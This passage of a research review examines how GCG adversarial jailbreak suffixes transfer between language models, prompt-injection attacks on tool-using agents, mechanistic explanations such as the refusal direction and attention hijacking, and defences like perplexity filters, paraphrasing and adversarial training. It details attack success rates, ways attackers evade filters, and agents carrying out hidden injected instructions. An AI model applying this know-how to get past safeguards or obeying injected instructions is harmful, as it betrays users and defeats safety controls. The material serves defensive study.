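Vicuna and Guanaco may be too different from these models to be useful sources, so Meade and colleagues also ran GCG directly on the preference-trained models, using six individually and three pairs. No suffix transferred consistently, and suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat failed even on the 13-billion-parameter version of the same model. But many of the searches also failed on their source models. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised that model's rate of harmful responses by only 4 points on average, and two of the three suffixes optimised on both Llama 2 models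 together produced no harmful responses from either. A suffix that does not work on its source is unlikely to work elsewhere, so this experiment is better evidence that the search is difficult than that suffixes do not transfer.

Meade and colleagues write that their results do not contradict the 2023 paper, and their definitions explain why. They call GCG unreliable if most runs fail to find a good suffix, and transfer inconsistent if a suffix fails on most other models. A suffix that breaks only one widely used model therefore counts as inconsistent, although it may be all an attacker needs. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. Their claim is milder in the journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), which concludes that the suffixes are "not consistently transferable".

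### Copying refusals without copying robustness

The models that learned to refuse only from example responses were easier targets. For example, suffixes from other models transferred well to Koala-7B and Saferpaca-7B. But these models come from different developers, so their pretraining or the amount of safety data could explain the difference just as well as the training method.

A comparison by Meade and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of the training method. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on ordinary conversations, with responses written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. The resulting model had the same pretraining as the chat model but had learned to refuse by imitating it. On five sets of harmful requests without any suffix, the imitation gave a harmful response 0.2% of the time on average and the chat model never did, so the two would appear equally safe in an ordinary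 safety test. But when the experimenters ran GCG directly on each model, it broke the imitation within the first few steps and made slow progress on the chat model.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse without learning to withstand adversarial suffixes. It does not show that preference training is enough to protect a model, because suffixes from Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences.

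### What later tests agree on

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, tested a lightly adapted version of GCG as a baseline. They optimised universal suffixes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tried them on 200 requests from *HarmBench*, and scored the responses with the benchmark's classifier. The success rate averaged 18.4% across seven target models.

Three runs of the search gave widely varying results. Success on GPT-3.5 averaged 46.8%, with a standard deviation of 17.9 points, so one suffix might work on 30% of the requests and the next on 65%. Success on the source model averaged 31.5%, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points. A researcher who reported the best of three suffixes would publish a much higher figure than one who reported the average from the same experiment.

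*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, February 2026) reports transfer rates between five open models of about 7 billion parameters each, using 100 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as the judge. The comparison by target below combines these rates with the earlier results. All the rates are for suffixes that aim at an affirmative opening, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Target | Zou and colleagues, best single suffix | Meade and colleagues, average rise over no suffix | Yang and colleagues, average of three suffixes | Eddoubi and colleagues, range over four source models |
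|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.4% | Transfer reproduced | 46.8% | – |
| GPT-4 | 34.5% | Little transfer | 5.8% | – |
| Vicuna-7B | – | – | 17.8% | 15–25% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | – | 0 points | 2.2% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B | – | 0 points | 0.3% | – |

The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 in every test of it, and they transferred little or not at all to Llama 2 and Gemma in all the later tests. The results conflict only for GPT-4, and the two tests of it differed in several ways. Zou and colleagues tested a March 2023 version with suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco, and reported the best of three results. Yang and colleagues tested a November 2023 version with suffixes from Llama 3 and harder requests, and reported the average of three. Any of these differences could have lowered the rate in the second test.

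The target model seems to matter more than the source model. In the tests by Eddoubi and colleagues, suffixes from the other four models worked on 33% to 44% of requests to Mistral-7B, while no suffix from another model worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Transfer is also not symmetric, since suffixes from Llama 2 worked on 44% of requests to Mistral but none worked in the other direction. The comparison has no rate for requests without a suffix, so part of Mistral's high rate may come from requests it would have answered anyway.

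All these tests used the standard GCG objective, and a different objective can produce different results. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, report transfer rates of 90% on GPT-3.5, 86% on GPT-4o-mini, 76% on GPT-4o, 54% on o1-mini, 48% on o1-preview, 66% on o3-mini and 90% on DeepSeek's reasoning model. They also argue that suffixes optimised on a single model and a single request are already universal and transferable, which conflicts with what Meade and colleagues found on Llama 2 and Gemma. The high rates don't resolve that disagreement, because they come from a changed objective and other target models. But they show that a model can withstand standard GCG suffixes and still be vulnerable to suffixes optimised differently, so the low rates in the table are weak evidence of safety.

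### Suffixes against agents

The most recent cross-family measurements come from a different kind of attack, prompt injection against agents. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email or transfer money. The attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a message or a web page, and the agent follows it as if the user had given it.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used GCG to optimise strings around such instructions on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They then tested the strings unchanged on seven other models in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's instruction, so no judge was needed. Some strings targeted one combination of user task and instruction, and others were universal,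 optimised on a range of combinations.

| Model | Strings for a single task | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Hofer and colleagues put the success rate within the Qwen family at about 25% to 36%, though the Thinking variant, which writes out its reasoning first, falls slightly below that range. On Qwen3-32B, the universal strings kept about three quarters of the success rate they had on the source model, compared with two fifths for the single-task strings. This fits the overfitting explanation, since a string that has to work on many tasks can rely less on the details of any one of them.

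The source rates are high because the experimenters kept only cases where the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B at least some of the time. Across all 80 combinations of task and instruction, GCG succeeded 23.0% of the time with single-task strings and 24.1% with universal ones. This selection is reasonable for a study of transfer, and an attacker with access to the source model could do the same. But it left only 20 combinations, and a rate of 7.7% on Gemini could come from one or two of them.

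Some of the success within the Qwen family may come from the attacker's plain-language instruction, which the injected text contains alongside the optimised tokens. On Qwen3-4B, that instruction alone worked about 25% of the time in the messaging tasks and 20% in the banking tasks. The transfer rates do not separate the effect of the instruction from that of the tokens.

GCG was also a fairly weak attack in this setting. On the office and messaging tasks, the version that used gradients succeeded about 25% of the time on Qwen3-4B, while a version that picked its replacement tokens at random succeeded about 33% of the time. A stronger search might produce strings that transfer better.

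### Comparing injection with refusal

A jailbreak overcomes a model's refusal. In a prompt injection, the requested action may be harmless, such as sending an email, and the model's mistake is following instructions from the wrong person. Developers can train a model to resist one without making it resist the other, so a prompt injection rate below 2% on GPT-5 does not mean that fewer than 2% of harmful requests would succeed with a suffix from Qwen. The drop from 46.9% on GPT-4 in 2023 to below 2% on GPT-5 is also not a measure of progress, because the tasks, sources and counting methods all differ.

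The drop from source to target within each experiment is easier to compare, since the search is much the same in both settings. Strings found on Qwen worked on larger Qwen models but mostly failed on other families. Zou and colleagues likewise found that suffixes from Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models, but suffixes did not transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2. Being in the same family therefore seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee transfer. Suffixes also sometimes work on models from another developer, as they did on GPT-3.5.

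A model can still be vulnerable to other prompt injections when strings transfer to it poorly. Hofer and colleagues also attacked GPT-5 with a black-box method, in which another language model writes injections in ordinary prose and revises them after each response. The universal version succeeded in 4.7% of trials, but it succeeded at least once in four attempts on 30% of the combinations. An attacker who can send many queries to GPT-5 is better off searching for injections on it directly than reusing strings found on Qwen.

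Published transfer rates for GCG appear to stop at models from 2025. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), the newest relevant benchmark, covers later models but tests a broader range of attacks. It hides instructions in files, command output and other material that an agent encounters while working on a computer. Its software can disguise these instructions with GCG, but the main results pool all the attacks on a model into one rate. A language model judged the attacks successful 12.6% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 41.9% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.2%, which the researchers attribute to a cost limit that cut its runs short. The rate was 26.3% on GPT-5, where fewer than 2% of the strings from Qwen3-4B had worked. GPT-5 often treated the hidden instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out along with the user's task.

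## Why some suffixes transfer: a study of 10,000 suffixes per model

Transfer rates don't explain why some suffixes transfer and others fail. To investigate this, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models and measured how each suffix changed the model's internal state when they added it to other requests. Their paper, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, mostly analyzes transfer from one request to another on the same model, with a smaller part on transfer between two models.

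### The refusal direction

As a model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation, which every layer updates. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number, usually thousands in total. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal depends largely on one direction in this space.

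To find the direction, they ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations just before the response. They averaged each group and subtracted:

v = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

Each layer and token position gives a candidate for v. Arditi and colleagues compared the candidates on separate prompts and kept the one that best controlled refusal with little other effect on the model. Removing that direction from the activations made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. The method worked on all 13 open models they tried, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

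These interventions show that the direction affects refusal, which a difference between two averages could not show by itself. It is less clear what the direction represents. Ball and colleagues describe it as the model's internal representation of harmfulness, while Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" only as a label for what it does. Arditi and colleagues also mention earlier research in which suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. If that is right, a model may represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses a version more closely tied to refusal, subtracting the average for prompts that the model answered from the average for prompts that it refused.

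### Four possible predictors

Ball and colleagues tested four quantities that might predict whether a suffix optimised for request q also works on request q′. In the formulas below, a is the activation at the end of q′ alone, and a_s is the activation when the suffix is added. E(q) is an embedding of the whole request, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. A dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and ‖x‖ is the length of x.

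| Quantity | Formula | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity | E(q)·E(q′) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(q′)‖) | Suffixes transfer better between requests with similar meanings |
| Refusal connectivity | a·v | Requests with a high value are harder to jailbreak |
| Suffix push | a·v − a_s·v | Suffixes that move the activation further away from refusal transfer better |
| Orthogonal shift | ‖(a_s − P(a_s)) − (a − P(a))‖, where P(x) = (x·v / ‖v‖²) v | Suffixes that move the activation further in other directions transfer better |

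P(x) is the part of x along the refusal direction, so the last formula removes that part from both activations and measures the distance between the two remainders.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the refusal direction is (1,0). A request has the activation (3,1), and adding a suffix moves it to (0.5,2). The refusal connectivity is 3, the push is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the orthogonal shift is the change in the other coordinate, 2 − 1 = 1. In a real model, the orthogonal shift is a single length calculated across thousands of dimensions, so two suffixes can have the same shift even though they move the activation in unrelated directions.

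### The experiment

Ball and colleagues ran GCG against Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each of the 100 harmful requests in *JailbreakBench*, they optimised one suffix with each of 100 random seeds, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tested each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 observations per model.

Llama-3-70B judged the responses, as it does in *JailbreakBench*. A research assistant checked 2,000 of its verdicts and agreed with all but 27 (98.65%). This is good agreement, but small errors matter when successes are rare. In one part of the experiment, ordinary GCG suffixes succeeded on only 1.4% of attempts against Llama 3.2. If the judge mistook even 1% of failures for successes, most of the recorded successes there would be false.

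Success varied widely across requests, suffixes and models. Some requests could be jailbroken with many different suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A few suffixes failed on the request they were generated for but worked on others. Qwen was the easiest of the four models to jailbreak, and Llama 3.2 was much harder.

### Similarity explains little

Ball and colleagues compared the predictors using logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of success change as a predictor rises. They measured each predictor in standard deviations, so a coefficient of c means that a rise of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e^c. The regression also accounted for some requests being easy to jailbreak with any suffix and some suffixes being strong on any request.

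Semantic similarity between requests had a positive coefficient on every model, but it accounted for at most 4.8% of the variation in transfer (marginal R² from 0.000 to 0.048). The study measured similarity with the model's own activations and with a separate embedding model. The activations gave the larger effects, with coefficients from 0.058 on Vicuna to 0.651 on Qwen. A coefficient of 0.651 roughly doubles the odds of transfer. Overall, a suffix made for one request about fraud is only slightly more likely to work on another request about fraud than on a request about something else. This is consistent with universal suffixes working on unrelated requests.

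### Push explains more

The other three quantities each describe a pairing of one request with one suffix. Ball and colleagues first tested each quantity alone, then all three together with interaction terms. An asterisk marks coefficients that are not statistically significant.

| | Qwen | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity, alone | 0.31* | −1.54 | 0.08* | 0.07* |
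| Refusal connectivity, joint | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18* |
| Suffix push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Suffix push, joint | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, joint | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Marginal R², joint | 0.688 | 0.495 | 0.592 | 0.194 |

In the joint analysis, push has the largest coefficient on every model except Vicuna, but its practical effect varies greatly between models. On Qwen, the fitted regression gives a 2.9% chance of success for an average request and suffix, and 39% if push is one standard deviation above average. On Llama 3.2, the same increase in push raises the predicted chance from 0.14% to 0.41%. The three quantities together also explain much less of the variation on Llama 3.2 than on the other models.

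Refusal connectivity alone is a weak predictor on three of the models, but on two of those three it becomes a strong negative predictor in the joint analysis. A possible reason is that the joint analysis compares requests at equal push, so a request that starts higher also ends closer to refusal. Connectivity minus push is the amount of the refusal direction that remains after the suffix. This is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 in the example above, but 1.5 for a request that starts at 4 and receives the same push. When push is not held equal, suffixes may push further on requests that start higher, which would hide the effect. Push and connectivity are then more like two parts of one measurement, the activation's final position along the refusal direction, than two separate causes.

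There are two reasons to be cautious about Vicuna's large coefficient for connectivity. Connectivity varies more across requests on Vicuna than on the other models, so one standard deviation covers a wider range. The regressions also include all 100 requests, some of which Vicuna answers without any suffix. If those requests have low connectivity, as Ball and colleagues suggest, part of the coefficient reflects ordinary compliance rather than transfer.

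Orthogonal shift is a weaker and less consistent predictor. Its coefficient is positive on all four models when it is analyzed alone, but negative on Vicuna and Llama 2 in the joint analysis. A suffix that moves an activation a long way probably moves it in many directions at once, so much of the apparent benefit of orthogonal shift may come from the push that accompanies it.

The number of observations makes the evidence look more precise than it is. With 990,000 pairs, even the coefficient of 0.08 for Vicuna's orthogonal shift is statistically significant, so a coefficient's size is more informative than its significance. Refusal connectivity depends only on the request, so it has only 100 values per model, however many suffixes there are.

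The finding about push also follows partly from the method. Arditi and colleagues select the refusal direction because it controls refusal, and the push for each pair comes from activations that already reflect both the request and the suffix. We would therefore expect suffixes that prevent refusal to move the activation away from that direction. The regressions measure how much of the outcome this movement accounts for, but they do not explain why a suffix produces it on a new request. Interventions on requests and suffixes supported the correlations.

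### From Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but not back

Ball and colleagues also exchanged suffixes between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. The earlier results for Llama 2 and Mistral-7B follow the same pattern, as suffixes transferred only from the more resistant model to the less resistant one. A plausible reason is that a suffix needs a larger effect to succeed on a resistant model, and this effect is more than enough on an easier one.

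For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the regression resembles the one for Qwen alone, with coefficients of 1.34 for push, −1.26 for refusal connectivity and 0.53 for orthogonal shift. In the other direction, none of the three is significant. Ball and colleagues attribute this to the very small number of successes, which leaves the regression almost no variation to explain. The lack of significance does not show that a different mechanism governs transfer to Llama 3.2. Overall, the evidence on transfer between models is much more limited, with one pair of small models and 9,900 observations in each direction.

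### How a suffix draws attention from the request

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examines an earlier step in the process: attention, the part of a language model that carries information from one token to another. At each layer, a token's activation takes in a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it. A few fixed markers come just before the response, ending the user's turn and beginning the model's. Ben-Tov and colleagues argue that a successful suffix supplies most of what these markers take in, leaving the request with little influence.

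They took 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma2-2B and blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the final markers. Almost every attack then failed, while blocking the flow from the suffix to other tokens only occasionally stopped an attack. The attacks still failed when they forced the response to begin with "Sure". Even when they supplied a full affirmative opening, blocking the flow to the markers defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. A suffix therefore does more than produce the opening that GCG uses as its target.

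They also ran the test in reverse. For 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same request, they copied the attention output at the final markers from the successful attack into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Together, the two tests show that this route is necessary for nearly all the attacks and sufficient for most of them.

To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculate how much each part of the prompt contributes to the attention output at the last marker:

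dominance = (contribution of the part · total output) / (total output · total output)

Suppose the suffix contributes (3,1) and the request contributes (1,−1), for a total of (4,0). The dominance of each part is its dot product with the total, divided by the total's squared length. The suffix's dominance is therefore 12/16, or 75%, and the request's is 4/16, or 25%. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreak instructions.

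More dominant suffixes also tended to be more universal. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 at the layer where it was strongest (1 would mean identical rankings). The relationship held when Ben-Tov and colleagues measured dominance only in attempts that ended in refusal, so high dominance is not merely a consequence of success. This makes dominance a more independent predictor than push. But the correlation leaves much unexplained, and most of the analysis uses one model with 2 billion parameters.

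The attention account fits well with the refusal-direction account. Arditi and colleagues had already examined one suffix on Qwen 1.8B, focusing on the eight attention heads (parallel units of the attention mechanism) that contribute most to refusal. These heads normally draw on the harmful request. When the suffix was added, they drew on it instead and contributed much less to the refusal direction, while random suffixes of the same length had no such effect. Dominance may therefore come first and cause the push. However, the evidence for this link comes from one suffix on one model, and Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open how the directions that a suffix amplifies relate to the refusal direction.

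On this account, a suffix should work on many requests if it dominates the final markers regardless of the request. To transfer to another model, it would have to dominate that model's final markers too. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured universality within each model, so they did not test the prediction about transfer.

### Models that learn from the same data

None of these measurements explains why two separately trained models respond to the same unreadable string. Zou and colleagues suspected that Vicuna's suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had imitated ChatGPT. To test this, they proposed training models to imitate Claude or GPT-4 and checking whether suffixes then transferred better to the imitated model.

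Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a close equivalent on open models. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model on the other's responses to harmless instructions. Jailbreaks from the imitating model then worked better on the model it imitated, including suffixes that they optimised with GCG after this training. The training used none of the imitated model's responses to harmful requests, so the improvement did not depend on copying its refusals.

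This strongly supports the idea that imitation can cause transfer. It does not establish how much of the transfer from Vicuna to GPT-3.5 came from imitation, and imitation cannot easily explain why the same suffixes also worked on Claude 1 and PaLM-2. Zou and colleagues suspected that some transfer may occur between any models trained on similar sources.

Angell and colleagues also compared 20 open models from three families, using a fixed set of 10,329 jailbreak prompts. They called two models similar if both tended to place the same harmless prompts close together in their activation spaces. When two models were highly similar, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. The same was true of some dissimilar models, so similarity is helpful but not necessary. The prompts came from 33 varied jailbreak strategies, so this comparison provides weaker evidence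 about optimised suffixes than the imitation experiment does. Similarity also cannot explain the asymmetry between Llama 3.2 and Qwen, because it is the same in both directions.

### Shared features in image models

Research on image classifiers offers a broader explanation. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that classifiers learn "non-robust features", which are patterns that help predict the right label even though a tiny change to the image can reverse them. People do not notice these patterns, but training a classifier only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them.

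They tested this by making small changes to images so that a standard classifier mislabelled each one. A picture might still look like a dog to a person, although the classifier now called it a cat. They then trained a new classifier on the changed pictures with these wrong labels, and it achieved good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled images. The changes must therefore have contained patterns that are useful for recognising real cats, since the visible content of the training pictures would have taught the new classifier to call dogs cats.

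If separately trained models learn the same non-robust features, an attack that exploits those features should transfer between them. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) had already found that different image models share a large part of the space of inputs that fool them. It also found cases in which transfer does not occur.

This account predicts that suffixes will transfer between language models with similar training data, even if neither model imitates the other. The text classifiers that Wallace and colleagues attacked with single words fit it reasonably well, because the words matched biases in the data. It is less clear whether suffixes on chat models fit, because none of the studies discussed here ran the equivalent of the image experiment, which would be to train a chat model on the patterns in suffixes and see whether they predict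 anything useful. Post-training must matter as well as pretraining data, because Meade and colleagues' imitation of Llama-2-7B-Chat had the same pretraining as the original but was much easier to break.

### Why text can transfer when activations do not

The refusal direction belongs to a particular model, and two models can represent the same information in different coordinates. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show mathematically why this need not prevent a suffix from transferring. Suppose a model turns an input x into an activation φ(x) and calculates its output as w·φ(x). A second model uses the activation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix, for example one that rotates the space. Its output is

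(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x)

The two models give the same output for every input, so any change to the input has the same effect on both. But if an attacker adds a change δ directly to the activation, the first model's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ). With a random rotation in 2,048 dimensions, the attack that works best on the first model would have, on average, about 2% as large an effect on the second, and that effect would be as likely to go against the attacker's aim as toward it.

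Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments. They optimised inputs that enter a language model as continuous numbers rather than as tokens, and these mostly failed on other models. Text suffixes transferred between models that accept both images and text, with success rates from 0% to 100%. They also found some evidence that transfer was stronger when two models used the same underlying language model.

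This is compatible with the finding that similar activations predict transfer, because Angell and colleagues' measure of similarity depends only on which prompts lie close together, and a rotation does not change that. Two models can have completely different coordinates and still count as identical by this measure. A suffix can therefore push both models away from refusal even though their refusal directions, written as lists of numbers, have nothing in common.

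### From small open models to large closed ones

Ball and colleagues studied models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, at a time when commercial models were already far larger. Some of the underlying findings also hold for larger models. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues found that similarity predicted transfer more closely among models with at least 14 billion parameters than across all sizes. These are open models, however, and Arditi and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for proprietary ones.

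The relative importance of the predictors is less likely to hold for other models. It differs between Vicuna and the other three models, and the three geometric quantities explain little on Llama 3.2. Post-training could matter more than size, since Vicuna's used only example responses while the other models also had preference training or reinforcement learning. The study cannot separate these influences because its four models differ in size, family and training.

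Outsiders cannot measure push or dominance on a closed model because both require its activations. They can test the accounts' predictions about behaviour, such as whether imitating a model makes suffixes transfer to it. But if a suffix fails, as strings from Qwen mostly did on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they cannot tell whether the push was too small, the model started too far in the direction of refusal, or a filter blocked the text. The company that runs the model could check because it has the activations.

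## Defences against optimised suffixes

A developer can check or rewrite the prompt to stop a suffix before it reaches the model, or train the model to withstand it. Jain and colleagues tried simple versions of both in September 2023, two months after GCG appeared, using 20-token suffixes optimised jointly on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. Attacks have changed since then, but later papers still use some of these defences for comparison.

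### Why an optimised suffix stands out

GCG's loss does not reward a suffix for being likely text, and most sequences of tokens are very unlikely, so the suffix it produces usually looks random and raises the prompt's perplexity. A perplexity filter flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose each token of ordinary text has a loss of 3 and each token of an unreadable suffix has a loss of 9. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss.

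| Prompt | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary tokens | 3.0 | 20 |
| 20 ordinary tokens and a 20-token suffix | 6.0 | 403 |
| 380 ordinary tokens and the same suffix | 3.3 | 27 |

A perplexity threshold of 100 catches the suffix after a short request but misses it in a long text, because the ordinary tokens lower the average. A windowed filter instead splits the prompt into short chunks and flags the prompt if any chunk exceeds the threshold. With chunks of ten tokens, at least one lies entirely inside the suffix and has a perplexity of about 8,100, however long the rest of the prompt is.

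Jain and colleagues set each threshold at the highest value among AdvBench's harmful requests without suffixes, so the filters passed all of those requests. On five open models, the windowed filter caught every prompt with a suffix. The whole-prompt filter missed 1% of them on one model and none on the others.

The filters also flagged harmless prompts. The whole-prompt filter flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, and the windowed filter flagged an average of 8.9%. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%, depending on which model computed the perplexity. If one prompt in 10,000 contains an attack, a filter with a false-alarm rate of 8.9% raises about 890 false alarms for each attack it catches. Jain and colleagues conclude that a service could not reject so many legitimate prompts but could use a flag to decide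 which prompts need a second defence.

They also tested an attacker who knows about the filter and searches for a suffix that is both effective and likely, using the loss

L = (1 − α) L_target + α L_perplexity

where α sets how much weight the search gives to perplexity. At one value of α, nearly all the suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With more weight on perplexity, the suffixes worked no better than sending the request alone. In a further test with different suffix lengths, the best version succeeded 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time. If the two outcomes are independent, about 17% of attempts would do both. An attack on an image classifier would normally meet two such goals easily, but GCG can change only whole tokens and has far less room to trade one goal against the other.

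### Rewriting the prompt

Another defence uses the randomness of a suffix by having a second model paraphrase every prompt, which should keep the meaning of the request but lose the suffix's exact tokens. Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT as the second model.

They also tried retokenisation, which splits the same text into different tokens. For example, "studying" might become "study" and "ing". A model can usually still read the text, but the suffix is no longer the token sequence that the search optimised.

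| Model | Request alone | With suffix | With suffix, paraphrased | With suffix, retokenised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% | – |
| Falcon-7B | 78% | 70% | – | 78% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It had little effect on Alpaca, which complies with nearly every harmful request even without a suffix. Alpaca's compliance dropped slightly because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request. Retokenisation was much less effective, which fits the earlier finding that suffixes can transfer to models that split text differently. Retokenisation also raised Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%, probably because the model had learned to refuse text with the usual tokens.

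Paraphrasing and retokenisation both made answers to ordinary prompts worse. Paraphrasing lowered AlpacaEval scores by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. Part of the loss may have occurred because ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it. Retokenisation lowered Vicuna's win rate on the same test from 54.4% to 47.6%.

An attacker with the paraphraser's weights can defeat it by searching for a prompt that makes it output the suffix unchanged. Jain and colleagues showed this with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the paraphraser, which reproduced all ten tokens of an adversarial string. The attack is much harder if the service keeps the paraphraser and its instructions secret.

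### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the model by including attacks in its training data. In general form, the objective is

min_θ E[ max_{x′ ∈ B(x)} ℓ(f_θ(x′), y) ]

where x′ is an altered version of the input x, B(x) is the set of permitted alterations, f_θ is the model, y is the desired output, such as a refusal, and ℓ is the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the alteration that makes the desired output least likely. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the inputs that the attack finds.

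Finding suffixes to train against is extremely slow. At the 20 minutes per suffix that Mazeika and colleagues reported for GCG, attacking 10,000 training examples once would take a single processor about 139 days, and the suffixes would become outdated as the weights changed. Jain and colleagues tried to avoid this by mixing human-written harmful prompts, paired with refusals, into the training data. Further training Alpaca this way reduced its compliance with harmful requests from 95% to 89% without a suffix, but only from 96% to 95% with one. When they also trained the model to make the harmful responses less likely, it ended up repeating a single token in reply to almost any prompt.

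Mazeika and colleagues made it practical to train against GCG by keeping a pool of suffixes and continually updating it instead of starting each search from scratch. Their model, R2D2, is a version of Mistral-7B. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) measured a GCG success rate of 7.8% on R2D2 and 88.7% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, R2D2 got 6.00 and Mistral-7B-Instruct got 7.60. This difference may overstate how much adversarial training lowers the score, because R2D2 had only supervised fine-tuning and the two models differ in more than the defence.

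### Attacking activations to save computation

Adversarial training is faster when it alters the model's internal values instead of searching for tokens. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) alters the embeddings of the input tokens, and latent adversarial training (LAT) alters the activations at a later layer. Because these values are continuous, a few gradient steps are enough to find a damaging alteration. The alteration doesn't need to correspond to any text, since it is used only for training.

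Even so, the inner attack accounts for about two thirds of LAT's computation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces LAT's computation in two ways. The method computes the attack on a smaller copy of the model. The copy's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, lack the quarter of their neurons that matter least to the loss. The method also leaves the model's own weights fixed and trains only a small correction to the activations of the last tokens, where a suffix would be.

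The tests of the method used language models turned into classifiers, not chatbots. An attack counted as successful if its suffix changed the label the model gave a film review.

| Model | No defence | R2D2 method | CAT | LAT | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 58% | 8% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 19% | 19% | 14% | 33% |

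The alternative to LAT used 29.6% less computation per training step on average, ranging from 16% less on Llama to 41% less on Qwen. It classified 94% to 98% of unaltered reviews correctly, about the same as LAT. But GCG succeeded more often against it than against LAT on all three models, and suffixes of random tokens succeeded 38% of the time on Qwen, compared with 6% for LAT. He and colleagues describe this as a moderate loss of robustness, though GCG's success rate on Llama was more than seven times as high as it was against LAT.

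Latent adversarial training (LAT) looks like a large improvement over searching for tokens. On Llama, it used about 4% as much computation as R2D2, and far fewer attacks succeeded. However, a chatbot has to refuse some requests and still answer others well, while a classifier only has to preserve one correct label. He et al. leave tests on open-ended text for later work.

### Circuit breakers

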